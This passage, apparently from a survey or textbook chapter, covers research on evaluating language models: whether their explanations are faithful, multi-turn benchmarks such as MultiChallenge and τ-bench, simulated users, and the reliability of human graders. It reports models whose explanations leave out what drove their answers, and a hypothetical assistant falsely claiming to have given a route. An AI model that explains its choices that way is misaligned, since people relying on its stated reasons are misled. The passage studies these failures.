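Both routes are correct, so a program that checks the answer would accept either one. But if the model always explains its choice by the number of roads and never by their order, its explanations leave out something that affected the choice.

For each question, the faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and the share of explanations that cite them. Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 about medical cases, with 50 replies to each version of a question. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. One is asking for help with measurements and the other is checking the oven, and the model must say who is generally incompetent. The results for two of the models were:

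| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| The men's wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

Both models nearly always declined to choose and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the words about wealth, both often picked the man asking for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues infer that the models were reacting to the mention of social identity, probably because of safety training, and that their explanations left this out.

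GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had a large effect on its answers. The score was high because the explanations always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an even larger effect. The correlation can therefore be high despite a serious omission, so the table is more informative than the score.

On the social bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The 90% intervals were 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o, so 30 questions are too few to rank the models with confidence. All three models scored lower on the medical questions, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. In one case, a patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but none of its explanations mentioned it.

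The method depends on GPT-4o changing one concept without disturbing the others. Matton and colleagues found cases where this failed because two concepts were correlated.

### Predicting the model's next answer

People often want an explanation so they can predict what the model will do next. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether readers can use a model's explanations to predict its answers to altered questions, a property called counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. That answer would be false, but the test measures only whether the reader's prediction matches the model's answer.

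On the road map, suppose a model lists the shortest routes from A to F and explains that road B-D mattered. What it should answer once B-D closes depends on what it said about the road:

| What the model said about B-D | What a reader should expect once it closes |
|---|---|
| "Every route to F needs B-D." | No route |
| "B-D is on one of the two shortest routes, and the other goes through C." | A-C-D-E-F only |
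| "B-D mattered." | Nothing definite |

If the model gave the explanation in the top row and then answered A-C-D-E-F, its new answer would be right but its explanation would have misled the reader. If it answered that there was no route, its answer would be wrong but consistent with its explanation. Readers can't predict the new answer from the vague explanation in the bottom row, so this change can't test that explanation.

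Precision is the share of predictions that match the model's actual answers, counting only the altered questions for which the explanation allows a prediction. Generality measures how varied those questions are:

precision = matching predictions / all predictions

generality = 1 − average similarity between two of the altered questions

Suppose the explanation in the middle row lets a reader predict the model's answers after B-D closes, after C-D closes and after both close. If the model answers as predicted in the first two cases but not the third, precision is 2/3. The three questions are similar because they are all about closing roads into D. If their average similarity is 0.8, generality is only 0.2. An explanation that also allowed predictions about new roads or other destinations would be more general.

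Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Language models wrote the altered questions, and three people judged what answer, if any, each explanation implied. Precision ranged from 77% to 84%, compared with about 50% for guessing. In one example, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. It then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find. When the researchers made a model explain the answer it hadn't chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect a seriously misleading explanation.

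They also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. The raters agreed with one another to some extent, with a correlation of 0.39 between their scores. But plausibility had a correlation of only 0.01 with precision, which measures how well the explanations predicted the models. This is direct evidence for Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about human ratings.

Open-ended answers are harder to predict because a model could word a summary or description in many ways. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore has the reader infer a set of possible outputs instead of one. A prediction is correct if the model's output falls within the set. In practice, the researchers check whether the output contains the pieces of information the explanation led the reader to expect.

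A high precision score may owe little to the explanation, because a reader can often guess a model's answer from the question alone. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured accuracy with and without the explanation:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they fix 10 of every 30 mistakes, a gain of 33%. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. Each case described a person or a moral dilemma and asked a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five language models, some among the 18, made the predictions.

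Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, with gains from 11% to 37%. But all five predictors were still wrong for about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

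Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one from a model with no access to how the answer was produced. To test this, Mayne and colleagues substituted explanations from other models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. This is good evidence that models' explanations draw on some information about their own decisions that other models lack. The effect is small, though, because the substituted explanations still provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit.

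### Self-consistency or inner process?

All these experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. They regard consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might produce its answer by one internal process and its explanation by another, and the two could still match every time.

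To see whether the tests at least agreed with each other, they ran eight of them on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. These are the percentages of explanations that passed six of the tests on one task, judging whether one sentence implies another:

| Test | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insert words in the question | 65% | 58% |
| Plant a hint | 1% | 100% |
| Cut the reasoning short | 53% | 0% |
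| Replace the reasoning with dots | 57% | 0% |
| Add a mistake to the reasoning | 58% | 0% |
| Reword the reasoning | 47% | 100% |

GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, gets perfect scores on two tests and zero on the other three because its answer hardly ever changes. An unchanged answer passes the hint and rewording tests but fails the rest. We can therefore learn from these scores how GPT-2 responds to changes, but almost nothing about whether its explanations are true.

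Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, by hiding different combinations of words, and then compares the two patterns. It doesn't require editing the question for each test. If a model's answer depends mainly on the roads near D but its explanation depends mainly on the town names, the score will be low. They say this method comes closer to the model's inner workings but still measures self-consistency.

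One reply is that many users need explanations that correctly predict the model's behaviour. If a traveller wants to know how the model will respond to a closed road, an explanation that predicts the response is useful whatever happens inside the network. Mayne and colleagues define faithfulness by this kind of prediction. The reply is weaker when someone is checking whether a model is hiding its reasons, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether results from ordinary questions would hold for a model that was trying to mislead. They also criticise hint tests, because newer models follow hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine.

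Other researchers look for more direct evidence that the reasoning helps produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the reasoning. To measure the direct effect, they kept the original reasoning and added the hint to the question. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint but inserted the reasoning the model had written when given the hint.

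Suppose the probability of answering "five" is 5% with the original question and reasoning, 25% if only the professor's remark is added, and 45% if only the reasoning is replaced. The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40. In the experiment, the professor's hint had a statistically significant indirect effect for all three small models on all three question sets, even when the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer and wasn't merely a justification added afterwards. But someone reading reasoning that left out the professor wouldn't learn that the hint had influenced it.

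They also applied a test that retrains a model to forget one step of its reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. Among the explanations from one small Llama model that had failed the hint test and could be assessed this way, at least half passed. An explanation can therefore include steps that affect the model's answer and still omit the hint. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) attributes such conflicts to how each criterion is built, including which model responses it counts as favourable and how it combines the results into one number. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness measures as an open problem.

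The most direct way to validate a measure of faithfulness is to try it on models whose reasons are known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, approximated this by changing facts that a model relies on. One version of a model might be given the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions research is faithful only to the first version, so a good measure should score it higher for that version.

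The researchers tested seven measures with two models and four tasks, and counted how often each measure gave the faithful explanation the higher score. No measure reliably beat the 50% expected from guessing. The most dependable measure, rewording the reasoning, was significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. Replacing the reasoning with dots ranked 82% of pairs correctly for one model on simple facts, but only 28% for the other.

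Some of the very low scores arose because the test gives only a pass or a fail, and a tie between two explanations counted as a failure. The test that inserts words in the question scored 0% under this rule. The dots test scored 82% when measured by the change in the answer's probability, but only 1% when scored as pass or fail. Pass-or-fail tests may still be useful for estimating an overall rate, but they are poor at choosing between two explanations.

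The known reasons were also less certain than the design suggests. If an edit works, the model should assign a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one, but on the analogy task it did so less than half the time. In the main experiments, the researchers edited by putting the new facts in the prompt, so they knew what information the model received but couldn't observe how the model used it.

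## Scripted and simulated conversations

The methods described so far mostly judge one reply at a time. In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the context for the next, so two models given the same opening message can soon end up in different conversations. A mistake in the first reply may affect all the later ones. Users also react differently to the same reply. For example, one traveller might object when a model suggests a closed road, while another might set off without checking.

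### Turns, conversations and end results

Suppose a user asks for all the shortest routes from A to F on the road map, and then writes that road B-D has closed. The conversation might go in any of these ways:

| First reply | Reply after the closure |
|---|---|
| A-B-D-E-F and A-C-D-E-F | "Only A-C-D-E-F is left." |
| A-B-D-E-F only | "The other route I gave you, A-C-D-E-F, still works." |
| A-B-D-E-F only | "You can no longer get to F." |

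A turn score grades a single reply. A program that checks the second reply for the right route would pass the first two conversations. A score for the end result would also pass them, because the traveller finishes with a usable route. A score for the whole conversation should distinguish them, because in the second the model left out a route and then falsely claimed to have given it. In the third, the model repeats its first mistake by overlooking the road through C again, and the traveller now stays at home.

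Errors of this kind are common in programming, where users often add requirements one at a time. Programmers call the loss of something that used to work a *regression*. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 tasks over eight turns, and between 40% and 73% of the tasks lost behaviour that had been correct earlier. Later turns rarely restored it. A tester who checked only whether each new requirement worked would have missed these losses.

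Scores also tend to fall as conversations go on. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, a model grader gave GPT-5 an average of 75.2 out of 100 for its first replies and 59.0 for its second. But a patient's follow-up question may be harder than the opening one. To show that the conversation itself lowers scores, a test needs to present the same task both in a single turn and over several turns.

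### Fixed scripts

The simplest design is a fixed script, in which the tester writes all the user's messages in advance. Every model gets the same messages, and the test is easy to repeat. But the messages can't be adapted to the model's replies. For example, "B-D has closed, so which of your two routes is left?" makes no sense if the model gave only one route.

MT-Eval and MT-Bench-101, both from 2024, built on MT-Bench, an earlier test that relies on model graders. MT-Eval has longer conversations, and MT-Bench-101 divides conversational ability into finer categories. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, call most tests of this type episodic, meaning that each turn sets a small task that is related to the earlier ones, such as refining or expanding an answer, but can be scored separately. Episodic tests can follow a script whatever the model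 wrote before, but they leave out much of what makes conversation difficult, because the model seldom has to combine facts from several messages into one answer.

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all had near-perfect scores on MT-Bench and MT-Eval, so these tests could no longer separate the best models.

### One yes-or-no question per conversation

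Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, aimed their own scripts at four known weaknesses. MultiChallenge has 273 conversations of up to ten turns:

| What the model must do | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use a detail the user mentioned earlier | 113 | A user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy while choosing a restaurant, and later asks for dessert recipes |
| Keep following an instruction from the first message | 69 | The organiser of a children's film festival rules out films with a UK rating of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films |
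| Stay consistent with its own earlier replies | 50 | The model has explained that an e-reader needs registering after it connects to wi-fi, and the user then suggests that only choosing a book remains |
| Edit the right version of a text | 41 | A user changes a schedule several times, then refers back to an earlier version |

The model receives the whole conversation, including the assistant's earlier replies, and writes only the last reply. This avoids scripts that don't fit, since every model continues from the same history. The drawback is that the model didn't write the earlier replies, so a model that would have asked about allergies at the start gets no credit for it.

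The researchers used language models to generate the test conversations. One model planned how to provoke a failure, one played the user, and one of six leading models played the assistant. Human editors then revised the conversations and kept only those that at least three of the six models failed. The six models' average score could therefore hardly exceed 50%, however rarely they failed in ordinary use. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%.

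For each conversation, a person wrote one yes-or-no question, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. A model grader then answered it from the final reply alone. It agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time, compared with 36% when it judged the whole conversation without the question. A grader that marked every reply as a failure would probably have done better than 36%, because all six models failed more than half the conversations.

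Reliability improves because the question covers only one thing. After the road closure, the question might be whether the reply sends the traveller along B-D. A reply that refuses to suggest any route would pass, and so would one that uses a road that doesn't exist. A pass therefore shows only that the model avoided one particular failure.

Scores have risen steeply since 2025. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol led Scale Labs' leaderboard with 82.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 78.7% and Muse Spark with 75.5%. The margins of error are four to five points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 41.4%, because Scale Labs changed the grading model and revised about 54 test items in February 2026. Gupta and Siegel's *MultiChallenge Update* says the revisions were meant to reduce ambiguity. Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* page also warns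 that the test is biased against the six models used to select the conversations.

### Simulated customers with a checkable result

A simulated user is a language model that plays the person in a test conversation. Unlike a script, it can answer questions from the model being tested. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated user to test customer-service agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and must follow a written policy.

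In one task, the simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whatever saves the most money and wants to know both amounts. The agent doesn't see these instructions and has to find out what the customer wants. The two can word the conversation however they like, but at the end a program checks that the database matches the only acceptable outcome, here the return of the bottle, and that the agent's messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

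Writing instructions that allow only one acceptable outcome took a lot of work. If the instructions don't name a payment method, for example, the simulated customer may choose a different one each time. The researchers ran trial conversations, reworded the instructions and repeated this until they found no more ambiguities. Even so, four of the 40 GPT-4o failures they examined were due to typing errors or ambiguities in the instructions.

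The check can also pass a bad conversation. An agent that returns the bottle without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database in the right state. GPT-4o's success rate in the shop fell by only 4.4 percentage points when the researchers removed the policy, so a good score there is weak evidence that a model follows written rules. The drop was 22.4 points for the airline, whose rules are less intuitive.

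A customer-service agent needs to succeed every time, so Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed. If the agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts. The chance that two of those attempts picked at random both succeeded is 15/28, or 54%. The chance that at least one of them did is 27/28, or 96%. The second figure suits a programmer who can test several versions and keep one that works, but not a customer, who usually gets one attempt.

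GPT-4o, the best agent in 2024, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, with a 61% chance of success each time, it would have completed only about 2% of them eight times in a row. GPT-4o must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others, which the average doesn't show.

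The benchmark has since grown. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also operates tools, as in a technical support call. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, then corrected faulty tasks and added voice calls and a banking section in *τ³-Bench*, which systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* dates to March 2026. Sierra reports that text agents with reasoning complete about 85% of the tasks used for comparison with voice agents. In the banking section, where an agent must search 698 documents for the relevant rules, GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of the tasks, and about 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. Sierra later reported about 63 points still to gain, which implies that the best agent scored roughly 37%, though stronger models have appeared since.

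Published tasks can also leak into the systems being tested. The independent leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

### Splitting one instruction across a conversation

Laban and colleagues gave models the same task as a single message and as a conversation. They took instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into small pieces, which they call shards. In one school problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the other facts one message at a time.

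The answer is still five hours because the shards together contain the same information as the original problem. Revealing another shard, unlike closing road B-D, doesn't change the problem, so the benchmark's original scoring method still works.

The researchers split about 600 instructions from six kinds of task into pieces and tested 15 models, with ten conversations for each instruction. GPT-4o-mini played the user. It revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation, so a model that asked about melting would be told about melting. The models could answer at any point. According to the 2026 conference version of the paper, each conversation was scored on the model's best attempt, which gives conversations an advantage over single messages. The researchers inspected several hundred conversations and found that mistakes by the simulator or the scoring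 components had disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2%.

Splitting an instruction also rewords it, which could lose information. As a control, the models received all the pieces at once as a list. These are the scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1:

| Task | Original message | Pieces in one list | Pieces over several turns | Drop from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 25% |
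| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 51% |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 34% |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 23% |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 48% |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50% |

The average drop across all models and tasks was 39%. This is relative, so a fall from 26.5 to 13.3 counts for more than a fall from 96.6 to 72.6. When given the list, models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The caption results are the least convincing evidence because they are scored with BLEU, but the drop also appears where a program runs the code or checks the number.

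Another experiment shows that earlier turns can lower a model's score. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with the list and 59.1 when the pieces came over several turns. When the user then restated everything in one last message, the score recovered only to 76.6. The model now had all the information in one place, as it had with the list, so the remaining gap must come from the earlier turns. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, fill in missing details with guesses, and then rely on their own wrong answers.

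GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed no such loss in translation. They did about as well when a ten-sentence document arrived two sentences at a time as when it arrived whole. They could translate each part without revising the earlier ones. This supports the criticism of episodic tests, because a model can do well on those and still struggle when a new fact changes the whole answer.

### Lost ability and lost reliability

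Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. They take the ten scores a model gets on one instruction and find the 90th percentile, which they call aptitude, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which they call unreliability:

aptitude = P₉₀

unreliability = P₉₀ − P₁₀

Unreliability here means variation in a model's performance, not disagreement among graders. Aptitude was on average 16% lower in conversation than with a single message, and unreliability was 112% higher. In conversation, a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average. The researchers conclude that models mostly become less reliable and lose only a little ability.

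The division is less clear than it sounds, because four of the six tasks are scored as simply right or wrong. With ten runs, the two measures then behave like this:

| Correct runs out of 10 | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that drops from ten correct runs to two still has the same aptitude by this measure. High aptitude therefore shows only that the model sometimes gets the task right in conversation, which is useful to someone who can recognise a right answer and is willing to start again.

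Making the models less random didn't make them reliable in conversation. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell to 2.8 for single messages but stayed at about 30 in conversation. A tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Results from 2026

The effect has shrunk in newer models, though the evidence is limited. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the accuracy drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% when writing Python.

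*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. Most of them also did worse when a question was spread over a conversation, but for different reasons. Some did worse as soon as the question was reworded as a series of clues, while others retrieved the right evidence but failed to use it across turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance, so the drop isn't inevitable.

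Training can remove much of this loss. The models in *Found in Conversation* (2026) lost at least 31% before special training, which recovered 75% to 100% of the gap. The paper also found a flaw in one of the tasks Laban and colleagues had used. The checker for software commands requires a strict format and rejected some replies whose content was correct. Some apparent failures to follow a conversation may therefore be formatting errors.

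All the sharded tests are limited by using a program with a narrow task as the user. Laban and colleagues think real conversations would go worse, because real users may never provide all the information, and some give up. But real conversations could also go better, because a person who sees a model make a wrong guess may correct it at once, whereas this simulated user moves on to the next piece of information.

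### Do simulated users behave like people?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people. They played the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and talked to an agent based on GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 simulators.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at the start, stay polite and seldom push back. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. The researchers call this an "easy mode" for the agent.

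They scored each kind of behaviour by how close the simulator's rate M was to the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness by this formula and 7 for short messages. An overall index combines such scores with measures of how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike, and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as GPT-5.1.

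A simulator can produce a realistic success rate without behaving realistically. Four models trained to imitate people all produced success rates below the human one, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following instructions. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. In a small trial, asking GPT-5-mini to act more like a person made it more lifelike in some respects but not overall, as its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

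The human conversations also cast doubt on the database check. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some disagreement is expected, because a customer can't see the database and may not know that the agent changed the wrong order. A customer may also be unhappy with an agent that correctly refuses a refund. Faulty tasks in the original benchmark probably explain some of the disagreement too. Neither measure can replace the other, because the check measures whether the agent did what the policy allows and the survey measures whether the customer was satisfied.

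### Different simulators, different scores

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent in τ-bench's shop and changed only the simulated customer:

| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The gap of almost nine points is as large as many differences between competing agents. If two teams test their agents with different simulators, we can't tell from the scores which agent is better.

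Seshadri and colleagues also had people take the customer's role in 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs.

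The first gap comes partly from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a 20% chance of success will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. Task selection is unlikely to explain the second gap, because a fresh set of simulated runs should score closer to the overall average, which was well above 39%.

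Among the human participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. For those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the older Black group had only 22 people. The simulated results also matched the human results less closely for speakers of African American Vernacular English in general. An average over all users can therefore hide an agent's poor performance with some of them, and testing with a single simulated customer who always behaves the same way won't reveal it. The participants were also acting out written instructions, so success rates may differ for customers with real problems.

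An error in a simulator's scores doesn't always change how it ranks agents. If agent X would succeed with 60% of people and agent Y with 65%, a simulator that adds ten points to both still ranks Y first, but one that adds ten points only to X wrongly ranks X first. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing checks on simulators would detect a fault like that in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They planted ten faults in a simulated user, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping too early, approving broken work or favouring one agent, and compared each faulty version with a normal one.

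Three existing sets of checks detected six, five and six of the ten faults. None detected the simulated user that favoured one agent, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Simulated users that approved broken work even received higher combined scores than the normal ones. The researchers' own set detected all ten faults, but this probably overstates how well it works, because they designed it after seeing what the others missed. The comparison also favours sets with more measures, because a set counts as detecting a fault if any one of its measures falls.

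They then used their checks to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions, in which people had worked with an agent on things like web apps and games. The simulator whose ranking of the agents came closest to the reference ranking was not the one that best preserved users' goals and habits, so a simulator can be good enough for choosing between agents without being a good imitation of any particular user.

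Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same. They don't recommend running every test with people, which would be slow and expensive.

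## How reliable human graders are

When no program can grade a reply, researchers usually ask people to do it. They also use human grades to test automatic measures, so errors in the grades affect much of the other evidence. The volunteers who graded short Twitter replies in 2016 largely agreed with one another, but people find longer and more fluent text much harder to grade.

### Scales, comparisons and rubrics

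On a rating scale, a grader gives each reply a number, often from 1 to 5. Averaging the numbers assumes that all graders mean the same thing by a 4, and that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers that paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge model-written text. More than half of the papers used a five-point scale, and most of those labelled only the two ends, so each worker had to decide what a 2, 3 or 4 meant.

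In a paired comparison, the grader sees two replies and picks the better one. Suppose one grader scores two explanations of the road map 4 and 3, and a stricter grader scores them 2 and 1. They disagree about both scores but would pick the same explanation. A comparison removes this difference in strictness, but it can't show whether both explanations are good or both are useless. It also relies on graders being able to reduce several qualities to a single preference, as do websites where the public votes on chatbots.

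Expert grading with a rubric assumes that the criteria cover every reply and that the experts interpret them the same way. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had three trained people use a rubric to each grade 60 one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the interpretations, which were graded on accuracy, nuance and coherence. The rubric described low and high scores but defined a 3 only as mid-level. A model grader's scores followed the same broad trends as the human scores but often differed from them on nuanced or non-literal interpretations, where a written rubric leaves the most to the grader's judgment.

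### Four causes of disagreement

Graders disagree for different reasons, and each has a different remedy:

| Cause | Example from the road map | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A grader skims the reply and misses a road that isn't on the map | More graders, or checks on attention |
| Lack of expertise | A grader can't work out whether the list of routes is complete | Graders who know the subject |
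| Vague criteria | "Rate completeness" leaves open whether a reply must show that three roads are too few | A clearer rubric |
| Real difference of judgment | One reader wants a single line, and another wants the full argument | Reporting both views |

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two kinds of unclear instructions. Ambiguous instructions lack context, so graders need more background. Vague instructions rely on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype", so graders need a definition.

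Karpinska and colleagues encountered all four causes in one project. They took 200 story prompts from Reddit and paired each with one story by a person and one by GPT-2, an early model. Three Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers graded each story. Some workers barely read the stories. Amazon recorded one worker as spending an average of six minutes on each story, but the median time between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median was below 40 seconds.

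These are the average grades out of 5. The ranges come from three groups of workers who graded the human stories on different days:

| Graders | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, stories shown separately | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers, stories side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, stories shown separately | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

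When the workers rated stories separately, whether they scored human writing above GPT-2's depended on the day of the test. The gap became clear when they saw both stories together, probably because they could judge each against the other. The teachers could tell the difference even when rating stories separately, although they reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use the scale. Rating 200 stories cost $187.50 with the teachers and $144 with the workers.

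The teachers still didn't agree closely. On coherence, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14 for the human stories and 0.17 for GPT-2's. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, but it works with any number of graders and can give more weight to larger disagreements.

Two of the teachers later regraded 60 stories on which they had disagreed most, without seeing their old marks, and then discussed them. In about 20% of cases, one of them contradicted their own earlier grade, which they attributed to a lapse. Other disagreements arose because a teacher lacked some background knowledge, or because slang broke textbook rules but suited the story. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories. The remaining differences came from how strict each teacher was.

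### What averaging can remove

Averaging removes errors that vary from grader to grader, but not errors that graders share. Suppose each grader's individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, and all graders share a bias of b. For the average of n grades:

expected squared error = b² + σ² / n

If b is half a point and σ is one point, the results are:

| Number of graders | From individual errors | From shared bias | Total |
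|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Going from one grader to four removes most of the error, but going from 25 to 100 removes almost no more. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) similarly recommends only five to ten ratings per item when crowd workers judge how typical a model's stories are. But the average may still be wrong if most graders miss the same fault, and adding graders won't correct it. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites evidence that crowd workers find it very hard to judge whether a text is useful or repeats itself.

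In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested whether untrained readers could tell model-written text from human text. Each of 780 people judged five stories, news articles or recipes. They were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 but only 49.9% with GPT-3, no better than guessing. They still rated about half of the texts "definitely" human or "definitely" machine.

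Combining votes would have helped with GPT-2. If readers made independent errors and every text were equally hard, a majority of 25 readers would be right about 79% of the time. With GPT-3, the majority would be right about half the time, because individual votes contained almost no information about who wrote the text.

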